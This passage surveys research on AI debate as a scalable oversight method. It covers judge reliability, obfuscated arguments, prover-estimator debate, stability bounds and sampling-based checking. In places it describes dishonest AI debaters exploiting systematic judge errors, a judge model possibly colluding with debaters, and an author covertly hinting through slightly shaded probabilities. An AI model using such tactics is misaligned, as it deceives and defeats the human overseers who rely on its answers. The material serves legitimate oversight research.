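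Like the 2018 theorem, this one assumes all-powerful debaters. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether the bound still holds when debaters have limited computing power. The proof also requires the debaters to know the judge's check well enough to write it out as a circuit. Nobody can do this for a human judge, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues list both human judgement and judges that are opaque models as open problems.

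### Twenty rounds of English

A person judges claims, and the count of bits leaves out the definitions and earlier statements that come with them. Under the 2019 rules that Barnes and colleagues tested, the judge received every round of the debate in a single document and might have to read the earlier rounds to understand the claims in the last one.

Each debater could write up to 250 characters of argument and 250 of objections in a round. Over twenty rounds, the number in the million-gate example, two debaters could write 20,000 characters, or about 3,300 words. A judge reading 240 words a minute would need about 14 minutes to read that much, but the researchers wanted judges to finish in ten.

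Showing the judge only the last round would save time, but Barnes and colleagues expected that a small piece of an argument would often be ambiguous on its own. In their example, "the displacement due to the iceberg" could mean the volume of ice below the waterline or the water pushed aside by the iceberg's weight. "Weight" could mean mass times gravity or the slightly smaller downward force that remains after allowing for the iceberg's buoyancy in air. It is also unclear whether the iceberg includes the air trapped inside it. The judge can't rule against a debater for being ambiguous, because the honest debater also has too few characters to be precise.

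The judge also has to decide how to treat claims that nobody disputed. When a debate ended with no challenged objections left, Barnes and colleagues told judges to assume that they would probably have accepted the objections a debater conceded, and that there were no other obvious objections. The researchers were fairly sure these assumptions were wrong. A dishonest debater with a 10% chance of winning gains by raising even a weak objection if it has a better than 10% chance of winning. The objections debaters raise or concede therefore depend partly on who is losing, which the judge doesn't know.

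### How sure the judge has to be

In the honest physics trees that Barnes and Christiano drew, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident at a leaf. The 2020 scoring rule can produce such a high threshold. Suppose the honest debater gives a true claim a probability of 99.9% and the dishonest one gives it 96%. The honest debater gains about 0.04 points if the judge finds the claim true and loses about 3.7 if the judge finds it false. On average, the honest debater comes out ahead only if the judge is at least 98.9% sure. At 95%, the judge correctly leans towards "true", but the dishonest debater still wins by about 0.15 points.

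Few people can reliably tell 99% from 96%, and testing whether they can takes many questions with known answers. Over 100 questions, a judge who is right 99% of the time makes one mistake on average, and one who is right 96% of the time makes four. But in about 9% of such tests, the weaker judge would make at most one mistake.

Several judges can be more reliable than one. If five people are each right 90% of the time and make their mistakes independently, their majority is right about 99.1% of the time. The extra judges don't help if all five make the same mistakes.

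### Mistakes that debaters can aim for

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* shows why shared mistakes matter. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, wrote it for an imagined AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The agent works in an offline datacentre for a fixed time, perhaps 12 hours, and sends back something like a research paper. The developers then reset the datacentre. They would have to defend four claims:

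1. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game about as well as possible.
2. An agent that plays this well gives wrong answers in only a small fraction of cases.
3. Continued training keeps that fraction small while the agent is in use.
4. The agent can't cause unacceptable harm with so few wrong answers.

Since the developers can't check the agent's answers directly, they compare debate with M, an imaginary procedure too large to run. M follows every argument and counterargument to its end and submits each endpoint to a judge, or usually to a model imitating one. The developers have to show that debate gives almost the same answers as M, and that M's answers are mostly true. The judge matters most to the second claim.

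Buhl and colleagues expect random mistakes by judges to average out over training, so they worry about systematic ones. People may be consistently wrong about some kinds of question, and the model may be consistently wrong about what people would say. It might also misrepresent them on purpose, perhaps by colluding with the debaters. Trial debates in mathematics could measure how often people are wrong, but accuracy there might not carry over to questions without known answers. It is also unclear how much systematic error would be acceptable. They consider getting good human input one of the hardest parts of the case.

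Repeating the debate helps only with random mistakes. Before using the agent's paper, the developers would run the debate several times and accept the paper only if the judges found it true every time. If judges approve a false paper 10% of the time at random, only 0.1% of false papers would pass three debates. But if the judges all share the mistake that the paper relies on, the extra debates won't catch it.

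Debaters may also learn where the judge makes mistakes. Suppose an honest author writes a million correct lines, and the judge would wrongly reject one in 1,000 of them. A dishonest reviewer then has about 1,000 lines to choose from, and needs only one to win. In a recursive debate, the dishonest debater can reach a leaf the judge would get wrong only through the branches it gets to choose, but it still has a reason to look for one. *Research update: RL on Debate Games shows Proposal Accuracy uplift* (2026) notes that training usually changes only the debaters, so strong debaters may find ways to exploit a weaker judge. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) raises a similar concern, that optimisation will leave AI-written research with mostly the mistakes human reviewers are least likely to catch. Debaters could also exploit known biases, which Recchia, Mangat and colleagues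 warn in *Confirmation Bias* can cause systematic errors in oversight.

UK AISI's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* proposes a rule for cases where people answer at most a fraction ε of questions wrongly and nobody knows which ones. The reviewer can replace the judge's answers with its own on any set of questions that makes up no more than that fraction. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, the author can win exactly when its argument survives every such set of replacements.

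The rule guards against false conclusions, but it also rejects some true ones. In the example of the 1,000 customer complaints, suppose 520 describe a hazard and the author claims that more than half do. If ε is 1% of the questions, the reviewer can overturn ten answers, leaving 510, and the author still wins. If ε is 3%, the reviewer can overturn 30, leaving 490, and the author loses even though its claim is true.

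ε depends on which questions you count. Trained debaters might steer towards leaf questions unlike any that people normally answer, and a judge who is wrong about 1% of ordinary questions could be wrong about most of those. A reader also asked how to measure ε when many of the questions have no known answers. The reply was that larger and more expert teams could give better answers in some cases. Otherwise, developers could raise ε until debate stopped being useful for the task and then lower it a little. ε would then reflect how much error the task allows, not how often people are wrong.

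### True at every leaf

A judge can be right about every leaf and still approve a bad argument. Suppose a study compares 200 subgroups and reports only the most surprising difference. By luck alone, about ten of the comparisons would be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The study can report the subgroup's size, the difference and the test result correctly, so a judge who checks any of these will find nothing wrong.

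Barnes and colleagues often saw something similar in the physics debates, where dishonest debaters broke the problem down incorrectly and then made only true claims, so the honest debater had no false claim to dispute. A later rule lets the debate continue on which answer the claims support, so the honest debater can bring up the other 199 comparisons. But the judge then has to decide how well several claims support a conclusion, which is harder than looking up a fact.

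Weighing evidence is even harder when the pieces are related. Five papers that analyse the same data support a claim much less strongly than five independent ones, and a judge who sees only one paper can't tell whether the others share its data. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* says debate may not work for such research, partly because debate has no good way to combine correlated evidence.

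The safety case sketch has the same weakness. Debates on questions such as "are there untrue claims in this paper?" might miss claims that are true but subtly misleading. Buhl and colleagues would also hold debates about the agent's actions while it prepares the paper, which could expose the 200 comparisons as the agent runs them. They think this would help somewhat but might not be enough.

A second fault comes from words that change meaning between branches. Suppose a debater argues that a company can't lose more than a day's worth of customer data:

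1. The company backs up all customer data every night.
2. If a company backs up all customer data every night, it can't lose more than a day's worth.

In the first branch, the debater defines customer data as names and invoices, which the company does back up. In the second, it defines customer data as everything customers have given the company, including uploaded files, which makes that branch's claim true. But the company doesn't back up the files, so the conclusion is false. A judge who sees only one branch and the definition used there will correctly approve that branch.

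Buhl and colleagues point out that even M, which puts every leaf to a judge, might not catch such an inconsistency if the judges see only leaves. Cross-examination avoids the problem because the opponent can ask a saved copy for one definition before choosing a branch. Prover-estimator debate, a newer recursive protocol, doesn't avoid it. One debater breaks a claim into subclaims and the other gives each a probability, but nothing penalises a debater for using a term inconsistently across the subclaims. Buhl and colleagues hope that a future protocol can combine cross-examination with prover-estimator debate, and list this as an open problem.

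### What writing everything down can fix

In a full-transcript debate, both definitions of customer data appear in one document, and the author can't change either after the reviewer objects. The reviewer can name the line that draws the conclusion, and the judge reads it with the two claims it relies on. If those claims include their definitions, the judge will see that the definitions don't match. If the definitions are 100,000 lines earlier, the judge may never see them. An author could repeat the relevant definitions in every line, but that would make each question to the judge longer.

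The reviewer also has to find the mismatch, and a million-line transcript has about 500 billion pairs of lines to compare. The reviewer can avoid comparing them all by collecting every line that uses a particular term, but two lines with the same wording may still mean different things.

Writing out the whole argument helps less with omissions. In the subgroup example, an author can report one comparison correctly and leave out the other 199. A procedure agreed on beforehand can include a step for checking whether the author reported every comparison, and if the author skips it, the reviewer has a line to name. If the author proposes its own procedure, someone has to notice if that step is missing. The formal protocol lets the reviewer name a line but not add a fact, so the objection succeeds only if the judge can see from the lines provided that the conclusion doesn't follow. In practice,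 the reviewer would need to be able to introduce the missing comparisons as evidence.

A transcript can also influence its readers even when every line is accurate enough to pass and the verdict is correct. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, point out that a debater can choose which true claims to present, how to frame them and in what order. When a full-transcript debate uses stated probabilities, for example, the author can adjust them by less than the judge can detect, and so hint at something that isn't under debate.

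The information in the hint grows with the square of the shading and in proportion to the number of lines. If the author shades each probability a tenth as much, it needs about 100 times as many lines to convey the same information, and a long transcript may have that many. This is a mathematical result about what an author could do, and Holland and colleagues don't report a model doing it. They suggest checking successive stretches of the transcript for errors that persist in one direction. This would limit how much the author could convey this way, but it would give the judge more work, and other kinds of hint could still go undetected.

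## Recursive protocols designed to withstand hidden flaws

Full-transcript debate defeats obfuscated arguments by requiring the author to write out the whole argument, which isn't possible when it is too long. Since 2024, researchers have therefore looked for recursive protocols in which a dishonest debater gains nothing from a flaw that neither side can find. In each design so far, the honest debater can win without knowing where the flaw is.

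### Planting a question with a known answer

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes trapdoor questions, which test whether a debater can answer the kind of question its argument relies on. In the factoring example, the reviewer can't tell which of the author's intervals contains a factor, but it can pick two large primes and multiply them. It then shows the product to a copy of the author that hasn't seen the debate and asks whether a particular interval contains a factor.

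Only the reviewer knows the answer. If the copy bluffs as the author did, the reviewer can win by moving the debate to the planted question, because it knows where its own primes are. If the copy answers correctly, the reviewer has to dispute a step of the original argument.

This works under two conditions. The reviewer must be able to make up a question together with its answer, and the question must be too hard for either debater to answer otherwise. The copy must also be unable to tell the planted question from a real one. If the reviewer chose its primes slightly differently from whoever made the original number, the copy might detect the difference and answer that it doesn't know, while still bluffing about real questions.

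Two similar puzzles about hash functions show how easily the first condition can fail:

- **Find an input with a given hash.** The reviewer picks a random input, computes its hash and asks for an input that produces it. The hash looks random to anyone who doesn't know the input, so the copy can't tell that the reviewer planted it.
- **Find a second input that, combined with a given one, produces a fixed hash.** The fixed hash might be a string of zeros. To plant this question, the reviewer would need a pair of inputs that works, and finding even one such pair is infeasible.

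The reviewer can work backwards in the first puzzle, by choosing an input and accepting whatever hash it produces, but not in the second, where the hash is fixed in advance.

The researchers considered restricting debates to problems where planting is always possible, but the obvious restriction still allows questions that an honest debater may be unable to answer. Suppose the reviewer draws a random network and a random path through it. If the path is short, the reviewer asks whether the network has a path at most that long. If the path is long, it asks whether the network has a path longer than some limit. In both cases, the path it drew guarantees that the answer is "yes". Finding the shortest path is easy, but finding the longest is intractable in general, so an honest author could fail the second kind of question.

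A reader raised a simpler objection, that the copy could answer "I don't know". The researchers replied that repeated answers like this would count against the author only if someone could show that the planted questions were about as hard as the original, and they didn't know how to state that assumption usefully. They promised a different protocol with better properties.

### A prover and an estimator

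In prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and Irving announced in June 2025, one debater, the prover, answers the question and splits its argument into subclaims. The other, the estimator, only has to say how likely each subclaim is to be true. The prover then tries to show that one of these probabilities is wrong, so the prover chooses where the debate continues.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrected an error in the main theorem in July 2026. In the corrected version, a debate goes as follows:

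1. The prover answers the question "yes" or "no", and the estimator gives the probability that the answer is "yes". A random draw turns this probability into a "yes" or "no". If the draw matches the prover's answer, the prover earns a small opening reward.
2. The prover says whether the estimator's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into q subclaims.
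3. The estimator goes through the subclaims in order and gives the probability that each is true, given the answers to those before it. A random draw settles each answer before the estimator moves on.
4. An agreed rule, such as a majority vote, combines these answers into an answer for the current claim. The prover gains if this differs from the estimator's earlier probability in the direction it named, and loses if it differs in the other direction. The amount is the size of the difference times a weight that grows each round.
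5. The prover picks one subclaim, and the next round is about that alone.
6. In the last round, a person judges the remaining claim, and this judgement replaces the random draws.

Whatever the prover gains, the estimator loses. If the prover says that a probability is about right, neither gains anything in that round.

### Why a hidden flaw earns almost nothing

Suppose a dishonest prover splits a false claim into ten subclaims that must all be true for the claim to hold. Exactly one is false, but neither debater knows which. In an ordinary recursive debate, the reviewer would have to guess, and would usually pick a true one and lose. Here the estimator can call the main claim false and give each subclaim a 90% chance of being true.

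The prover has to say whether 90% is too low or too high for whichever subclaim it picks. Suppose a person then judges that subclaim. If the prover said "too low", it gains 0.1 when the subclaim is true, which happens nine times in ten, and loses 0.9 when it is false, so its average gain is zero. Saying "too high" reverses the gains and losses, so the average is still zero. The prover could do better only if it knew more than the estimator about where the flaw was.

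The estimator's probabilities also have to be consistent. If it gave each of ten subclaims an independent 90% chance of being true, all ten would come out true about 35% of the time, even though it has rated the main claim as certainly false. It therefore makes each probability depend on the earlier draws. The first subclaim has a one in ten chance of being false. If it is drawn as true, the second has a one in nine chance, and so on. If the first nine are all drawn as true, the tenth is certain to be false. Every set of draws then contains exactly one false subclaim.

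The prover can hide the flaw deeper by splitting the chosen subclaim into ten parts again. Each new part has a one in 100 chance of being the false one, so the estimator gives each a 99% chance of being true. If the prover picks a true part, as it usually will, the estimator is off by one percentage point. With q parts per split, the likely error is 1/q after one split and 1/q² after two.

Real arguments may hide their flaws less evenly, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove more generally that, for any strategy the prover uses, there are probabilities that the prover can't distinguish from the truth on average. The construction starts with equal probabilities for every combination of answers. If a test built from the prover's strategy can tell these from the true answers, the probabilities are adjusted to remove the difference, and this repeats until no test works. Only a limited number of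 adjustments are necessary, so the estimator that produces the final probabilities isn't enormously more complex than the prover.

Nobody can follow this recipe, because each adjustment uses the true answers. The proof shows that a good estimator exists, but training would have to find it some other way.

### Stability and a drug trial

The estimator could also be the dishonest one. It can deny a true claim by the prover and spread the error over many subclaims, so that each probability looks only slightly wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues limit this with a condition they call stability. An argument has stability ρ if the error in the conclusion's probability is always at most ρ times the largest error in any subclaim's probability. A lower ρ means a more stable argument.

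Their example is a drug that two thirds of studies support. Suppose there are 18 studies, 12 of them find that the drug works, and the rule is a majority vote. The conclusion fails if three of the 12 are wrong, because only nine of the 18 then support it. A dishonest estimator can therefore claim that exactly three are wrong and that any three are equally likely. This lowers each study's probability by only 25 percentage points, from 100% to 75%, but lowers the conclusion's by 100 points, so the argument has stability 4.

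The error in the original theorem was in how it measured the estimator's mistakes. Its definition of stability used conditional probabilities, meaning each subclaim's probability given the answers before it, and covered only estimators whose conditional probabilities were all close to the truth. This excluded the dishonest estimator. Its overall error on each study is 25 points, but in the rare case that the draws make the first nine of the 12 studies true, it must give the last three a probability of zero, an error of 100 points on each. The corrected definition covers this estimator because it uses marginal probabilities, meaning each subclaim's overall chance of being true.

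Stability also determines the rewards. The weight grows by a factor of ρ each round, so with stability 4 and three splits, the weights are 1/64, 1/16, 1/4 and finally 1 for the human judgement. The opening reward is 1/256. Suppose the drug works, every split has stability 4, and the estimator says that the drug certainly doesn't work. To stay consistent, it has to misjudge at least one subclaim by 25 points. The honest prover picks the subclaim with the largest error, and the same thing happens again:

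| Stage | Smallest error the estimator can still have | Weight | Its loss if it tells the truth now |
|---|---|---|---|
| First split | 100 points | 1/64 | 1/64 |
| Second split | 25 points | 1/16 | 1/64 |
| Third split | 6.25 points | 1/4 | 1/64 |
| Human judgement | About 1.6 points | 1 | 1/64 |

By lying, the estimator avoids losing 1/256 at the start, because the prover doesn't get its opening reward, but it then loses at least 1/64, which is four times as much. The estimator therefore does best by being honest, and the honest prover then receives exactly its opening reward.

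### What Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove

By the completeness result, an honest prover receives at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, where d is the number of splits, however powerful the estimator is. The result requires the prover to know the right answer to every subclaim it might have to defend, and its argument to have stability ρ at every split.

The soundness result limits what a prover can gain by lying. For every strategy the prover might use, there is an estimator that keeps its average payoff to at most

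(share of questions the prover answers correctly) / ρ^(d+1) + η

where η is a small tolerance. A prover that is always wrong receives at most η.

Soundness doesn't require stability. An honest prover may be unable to win with an unstable argument, but a dishonest one still can't benefit from it. Brown-Cohen and Irving therefore say that the protocol needs stability to be useful but not to be safe.

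Together, the two results mean that honesty is rewarded in a limited sense. Suppose the tolerance is 1% of the opening reward, and the prover knows the answers and has stable arguments for at least 99% of questions. Training that comes close enough to the best strategies would then produce a prover that is wrong on fewer than 5% of questions.

The estimator's strategy depends on the prover's, so the theorem assumes that the prover commits to a strategy and the estimator responds as well as it can. Game theorists call the outcome of such a game a Stackelberg equilibrium. To approximate it, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest updating the estimator several times for every update to the prover. The result holds only on average over many questions, so the payoff in any one debate may not show which debater was right.

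### Testing the saving with numbers

Brown-Cohen and colleagues claim that the protocol needs much less computation than writing out the complete argument. They compare how the computation needed for each grows as arguments get longer. The figures below come from putting numbers into their formulas, not from their paper.

With stability 4 and three splits, the honest prover is guaranteed a payoff of only 1/256 per debate, while a prover that always lies gets close to zero. If chance typically moves the payoff of a single debate by 0.5, developers would need about 16,000 debates to reduce the random variation in the average to 1/256. Each further split divides the guaranteed payoff by four and multiplies the number of debates needed by 16.

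The estimator's cost is the larger problem. Up to a constant factor, the proof allows it this many operations, each of which may consult the prover's own strategy:

q × 2^(3q) × n × d² / η²

Here n is the length of the question in bits. The computation required grows with the inverse square of the tolerance η, so halving η quadruples it. Each additional subclaim multiplies it by more than eight, because the estimator has to represent the probability of every possible combination of answers.

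Suppose the question is 1,000 bits long, which is about 125 characters. Let the tolerance be 1% of the opening reward and the hidden constant be 1. With stability 4 and three splits, the costs are:

| Subclaims at each split | Leaves in the complete argument | Estimator's operations |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 216 | About 9 × 10^18 |
| 12 | 1,728 | About 5 × 10^24 |
| 18 | 5,832 | About 2 × 10^30 |

For arguments of this size, writing everything out would take far less work. Each further split multiplies the size of the complete argument by q, the number of subclaims per claim, and the estimator's work by slightly more than 16, so recursion can eventually require as little work as writing everything out only if q is greater than 16. With 48 subclaims per claim, this takes 121 splits, when the complete argument has about 10^203 leaves. Other values of q don't help much.

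An argument can be more stable than this. If all the studies agreed, the drug example would have stability 2. With 12 studies at each split, the recursive protocol would then catch up with the estimator at about 10^52 leaves. No one could write that many steps, but running the estimator at that size would be just as impossible.

Given these figures, the theorem doesn't establish a saving for any argument people could check. The protocol could still be useful, because the formula is an upper limit for any prover, however awkward its strategy, and a trained model might give good probabilities with far less work.

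The saving is clearer in the training signal. In an ordinary recursive debate with 18 subclaims at each of three splits, a reviewer that has to guess has a 1 in 5,832 chance of finding a single false leaf. The 1/256 gap between honest and dishonest payoffs is about 23 times as large as that chance.

### What happens to step-by-step proofs

The drug argument is fairly stable because no single study decides it. A conjunction is true only if every subclaim is true. If all q subclaims are true, a dishonest estimator can claim that exactly one is false, with each equally likely. This moves each probability by only 1/q but completely overturns the conclusion. A conjunction of q true claims therefore has stability q.

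A mathematical proof is a conjunction of this kind, since one wrong step breaks it. Suppose a proof has 1,048,576 steps and the prover keeps splitting it in half. Each of the 20 splits has stability 2, so the honest prover is guaranteed only 1/2^21, about one part in two million. A reviewer who checked one step at random would find a single false step about once in a million tries, so the recursive protocol's guarantee is no better than random checking. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept that proofs are unstable and point to Lean, a proof-checking program, as an alternative.

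Showing that a conjunction is false is much easier than showing that it is true. If the prover names one false subclaim, its argument fails only if it is wrong about that subclaim, so the argument has stability 1. A prover that knows where the bug is in a pull request can therefore easily defend the claim "this code has a bug". Instability is a problem when the prover has to defend the claim "this code has no bugs".

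To defend correct code, the prover needs overlapping evidence. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that the prover supply enough tests to show the code behaves correctly even if the estimator is uncertain about each one. For scientific claims, they compare stability to sensitivity analysis in a meta-analysis, where researchers drop one study at a time to see whether the conclusion changes.

They also show that the prover can make an unstable argument stable by replacing every human judgement with a majority vote over several independent pieces of evidence, a method von Neumann used to build reliable machines from unreliable parts. But if the pieces of evidence share an error, the vote can be wrong. The protocol can't detect this, so the human judge would have to decide whether the evidence is independent. Stability itself isn't necessary for safety, but if the prover achieves it by voting,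 safety depends on the evidence being independent.

The honest prover must know the answers, which also rules out some mathematical tricks. In the comments on the announcement, Irving explained that one can rewrite a problem in an algebraic form that always provides plenty of independent evidence. This would make any argument stable, but the prover might be unable to answer the rewritten questions.

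### How much the result changes the problem

Barnes commented that the technical work impressed her but shouldn't much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for recursive methods. She called the title *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* "a bit misleading" and said the protocol didn't solve the examples in her original post.

Jacob Pfau of UK AISI asked why. He thought the result should change many people's minds, unless they already knew that obfuscation threatens only completeness. Barnes answered that she had always seen it that way. A judge can always stay safe by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, but her 2020 post had asked how to tell honest arguments from dishonest ones. The new protocol doesn't distinguish between them when the arguments are unstable, so honest unstable arguments lose along with dishonest ones.

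Barnes also objected that the definition of stability excluded any argument in which errors can accumulate, such as a conjunction or a proof. This was true of the version she discussed, which required the conclusion's error to be smaller than the largest error in the subclaims. The corrected version allows larger values of ρ, so it no longer excludes conjunctions, but defending a conjunction is as hard as searching the whole tree.

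She saw two ways in which obfuscation might still turn out to be manageable:

- **It may be rare in practice.** Barnes thought that her own recipe for obfuscating any claim might fail under fairly weak assumptions about how debaters' knowledge is organised. Most true claims might also have a short, stable argument. She suggested that honest debaters in her physics experiments may have used the wrong tactics and should have relied more on independent lines of evidence. Models that learn to translate without seeing translated texts are a counterexample, though perhaps an unusual one.
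- **A protocol may be able to detect it.** Such a protocol would distinguish arguments whose flaws the debaters could quickly find from arguments whose flaws they couldn't. For example, a debater that understands number theory can soon tell whether a step in the proof of a primality test is wrong.

Irving agreed with her assessment and said that UK AISI hoped to run more experiments with people and build datasets that test for obfuscation. Pfau suggested a dataset of questions about whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another. The debaters would see the textbook's proof, but the judge wouldn't. A dishonest debater could offer a correct proof that the book doesn't use. The honest one would then have to argue from mathematical taste, and Pfau said it was unclear what independent evidence for that would look like.

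One reader asked what happens if the prover knows where the flaw is but the estimator doesn't. Irving replied that the theory assumes both debaters have the same heuristics, as they would if they were copies of one model. A stronger prover could steer the debate in ways the estimator couldn't counter. Letting the estimator see the prover's thoughts or context would help only if the two models were similar.

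Another reader, Charlie Steiner, asked about judges with a systematic bias, such as a tendency to find positive-sounding claims more probable. The prover writes the subclaims and chooses among them, so it could lead the estimator to a point where human judgements contradict one another. The estimator would then have to either be inconsistent or disagree with the judge. Irving accepted that bias could make even the fully expanded argument unsafe, before debate has any effect. He hoped that some protocols could withstand particular kinds of bias.

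### A simpler protocol for the same arguments

Li and colleagues published a simpler protocol in October 2026 that works for exactly the same class of arguments. The reviewer no longer gives probabilities. A round goes as follows:

1. The author splits the current claim into subclaims and says which are true and which are false. These answers must imply its answer to the current claim.
2. The reviewer calculates the stability of this split. If it is above an agreed limit ρ, the author loses immediately.
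3. Otherwise, the reviewer picks a subclaim at random, favouring those that matter more to the conclusion, and the next round is about that one.
4. After the last split, a person judges the remaining subclaim. The author wins if its answer agrees with the judgement.

Suppose the author claims that 12 of 18 studies support a drug. If most of the studies don't actually support it, then at most nine do, so at least three of the 12 answers are false. A reviewer who checks one of the 12 at random has at least a one in four chance of picking a false answer. If every split has stability at most 4, the debate stays on a false claim with probability at least 1/4 at each split, and the reviewer catches the lie after d splits with probability at least 1/4^d.

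An author who claims that 50 of 99 papers support a conclusion loses under this rule even if the claim is true. One wrong paper would overturn the majority, so the argument has stability 50. The author would have to find a different argument, and there may not be one.

The reviewer can check some claims more often than others. Suppose the drug argument also requires that all 18 studies tested the same compound. An error in that claim alone would overturn the argument, which raises the stability from 4 to 5. The reviewer should then check the compound one time in five and each of the 12 supporting studies one time in 15. Li and colleagues found that the calculation of stability also gives the best probabilities. They use fractional block sensitivity, a measure that equals stability and comes from the theory of how many inputs a program has to read.

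Repeating the debate catches a lie almost certainly. Here are the costs of catching one with a probability of 99%, if each split has 18 subclaims and stability 4. The figures follow from the theorem but aren't from Li and colleagues:

| Splits | Claims in the complete argument | Debates needed | Subclaims the author writes in those debates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6,174 | 293 | About 16,000 |
| 6 | 36 million | About 19,000 | About 2 million |
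| 9 | 210 billion | About 1.2 million | About 200 million |

With three splits, writing out the whole argument would still take less work. With nine, the author writes about a thousandth as much as the whole argument would require. But every debate ends in a human judgement, so nine splits would require 1.2 million judgements, compared with one for a full-transcript debate.

Training might not need so many debates per question, since it only has to reward honesty more than lying over many questions. But with nine splits, the reviewer might catch a lie only once in 262,144 debates, which is a very weak signal.

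The new protocol has several advantages over prover-estimator debate. The computation required no longer includes the factor of 2^(3q) or the inverse square of a tolerance. The reviewer needs to understand how the subclaims support the conclusion, but it doesn't have to know which ones are false. The guarantee also holds for each question separately rather than on average. Each debater's best strategy is to be honest whatever the other one does, so neither has to adapt to the other. Li and colleagues expect this to make training much more stable and tractable, though they haven't tested it.

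### A limit that better rules can't remove

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol of this kind can do much better. If every split of an argument has stability of at least ρ, a reviewer and judge together need at least 0.98 × ρ^d human judgements to be right 99% of the time. With stability 4 and three splits, they need at least 63.

The limit counts the reviewer's own predictions of human judgement as well as the judge's queries, so full-transcript debate doesn't contradict it. The judge makes a single query, but the reviewer has already predicted the answer to every step.

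For a step-by-step proof, the stability ρ equals the number of parts at each split, so ρ^d equals the number of leaves. The reviewer and judge together then have to check nearly all the leaves. Changing who chooses the next subclaim or how the rewards grow can't avoid this.

The limit assumes that every leaf contains a different question and that human judgement is a black box. Some of the strongest results about interactive proofs drop the black-box assumption and use the structure of the computation. Li and colleagues doubt that this could work for human judgement, because it would be like reading the code that produces it. They leave open whether a weaker assumption about human judgement would be enough, or whether a reviewer that can solve the same problems as the author could exploit the author's limits.

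## Checking a complete argument by sampling, without an opponent

Every protocol so far relies on a second debater to protect the judge. In the full-transcript debate about 1,000 customer complaints, for example, an author could falsify the total and still win if the reviewer kept quiet or named a correct line. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, July 2026) points out that debate assumes the two AI systems have a reason to argue against each other, that they are equally able, and that one of them is truthful. It shows that for some questions, the judge can instead check a single AI system, the prover, by asking about randomly chosen parts of its work. The prover still has to carry out the whole argument, as in a full-transcript debate.

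### When a few random checks are enough

Random checks are good at finding errors only when there are many errors to find. Chen and colleagues therefore require the computation to be robust. A computation is ε-robust if its result stays the same whenever at most a fraction ε of the human answers it uses are wrong. A false result then needs more than that fraction of wrong answers. If the judge picks k answers at random and puts those questions to people, the chance of missing every wrong answer is at most

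(1 − ε)^k

With ε = 1/8, the chance is 13.5% after 15 checks, below 1% after 35, and below one in a million after 104. The number of checks needed grows in proportion to 1/ε. The length of the argument doesn't appear in the formula, so 35 checks work as well for a billion answers as for a thousand.

In the complaints example, where a "yes" takes more than 500 hazards, the number of checks the judge needs depends on how close the count is:

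| People would find a hazard in | False answers needed to reach "yes" | Random checks for a 99% chance of hitting one |
|---|---|---|
| 375 complaints | 126 | 34 |
| 480 complaints | 21 | 195 |
| 500 complaints | 1 | 990 |

In the first row, ε is 1/8. A mathematical proof is always like the last row, because a single wrong step invalidates it. Barnes and Christiano made the same distinction in 2020, when they concluded that judges can trust an argument only if a random search could expose its errors.

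A better protocol can't remove this limit entirely. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan proved in 2025 that no efficient single-prover method works for every computation that consults a black box. The intuition, according to Chen and colleagues, is that the judge has to check every answer from the black box if the result depends on all of them being right.

Robustness resembles the stability that newer recursive protocols require, but it depends on the number of wrong answers across the whole argument rather than at one split. Even a deep argument can be robust enough to check by sampling. Suppose a conclusion rests on a majority vote among three claims, each of those rests on three more, and so on for ten levels, with 59,049 questions at the bottom. If people would answer "no" to all of them, a prover that wants a "yes" has to make two claims out of three false at every level, which requires false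 answers to 1,024 of the bottom questions. Those are only 1.7% of the total, but 264 random checks have a 99% chance of finding at least one.

### What redundancy can repair

Like Li and colleagues, Chen and colleagues think people shouldn't rely on a conclusion that a few human mistakes could overturn, so they consider robustness a natural requirement. They suggest that redundancy, such as rephrasing a question or taking the majority answer from several people, could make many tasks robust.

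Taking a majority vote of several people on each step protects against honest mistakes, but it does little against a prover that chooses where to lie. Suppose a proof has 1,000 steps and five people judge each one. To hide one false step, the prover has to falsify three of the 5,000 answers, or 0.06%. With one judge per step, it would have to falsify one in 1,000, or 0.1%, so random checks are even less likely to find the lie when there are five. Redundancy helps only if it is in the argument itself, so that no single step matters much. Chen and colleagues leave open how to characterize theoretically the tasks that allow this.

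In the long legal contract they also use as an example, if one passage in 1,000 is wrong, 35 random checks will find it only 3.5% of the time. Sampling can support the weaker claim that fewer than an eighth of the passages are wrong, but that isn't enough assurance to sign a contract.

### Why human judgement can't be turned into algebra

For ordinary programs, the judge needs neither an opponent nor a robust computation. The theorem IP = PSPACE (IP stands for interactive proofs) shows that a single prover can convince a judge of the right answer to any question in PSPACE, if the judge tosses coins. The PCP theorem shows that anyone with an ordinary written proof can rewrite it so that a judge needs to read only a few randomly chosen bits. In effect, the rewriting spreads a single error across much of the text.

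The proofs of these theorems translate logic into polynomials. With 1 for "true" and 0 for "false", "x and y" becomes x × y, and "not x" becomes 1 − x. These formulas also give values for other numbers, such as 5 or 17, and the judge can use those extra values to catch a lie. Two different polynomials of degree 1,000 in one variable agree at no more than 1,000 points. If the judge picks a point at random from a trillion, a false polynomial will match the true one there at most one time in a billion.

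This method only works if someone can work out every step of the computation at the extra points. For "x and y" this takes one multiplication, but nobody has a formula for a human judgement. A person can say whether a complaint describes a hazard, but not what the answer would be for a complaint whose first bit is 17 instead of 0 or 1.

A theorem relativises if it stays true when the computation can consult any black box. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that IP = PSPACE and the PCP theorem do not relativise. The 2018 debate theorem does, which is a large part of why researchers added a second debater. *How to Avoid Debate* notes that UK AISI's alignment team considers a result about interactive proofs relevant to AI safety only if it relativises.

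The sampling protocols use algebra where they can. In the complaints transcript, random checks would almost never find a single false running total. But once the human answers are given, the totals and other mechanical lines are an ordinary computation, so the judge can check them with the algebraic methods. The judge then only has to sample the human answers, and robustness ensures that the result can be false only if many of those answers are false.

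### Fixing the answers before the judge asks

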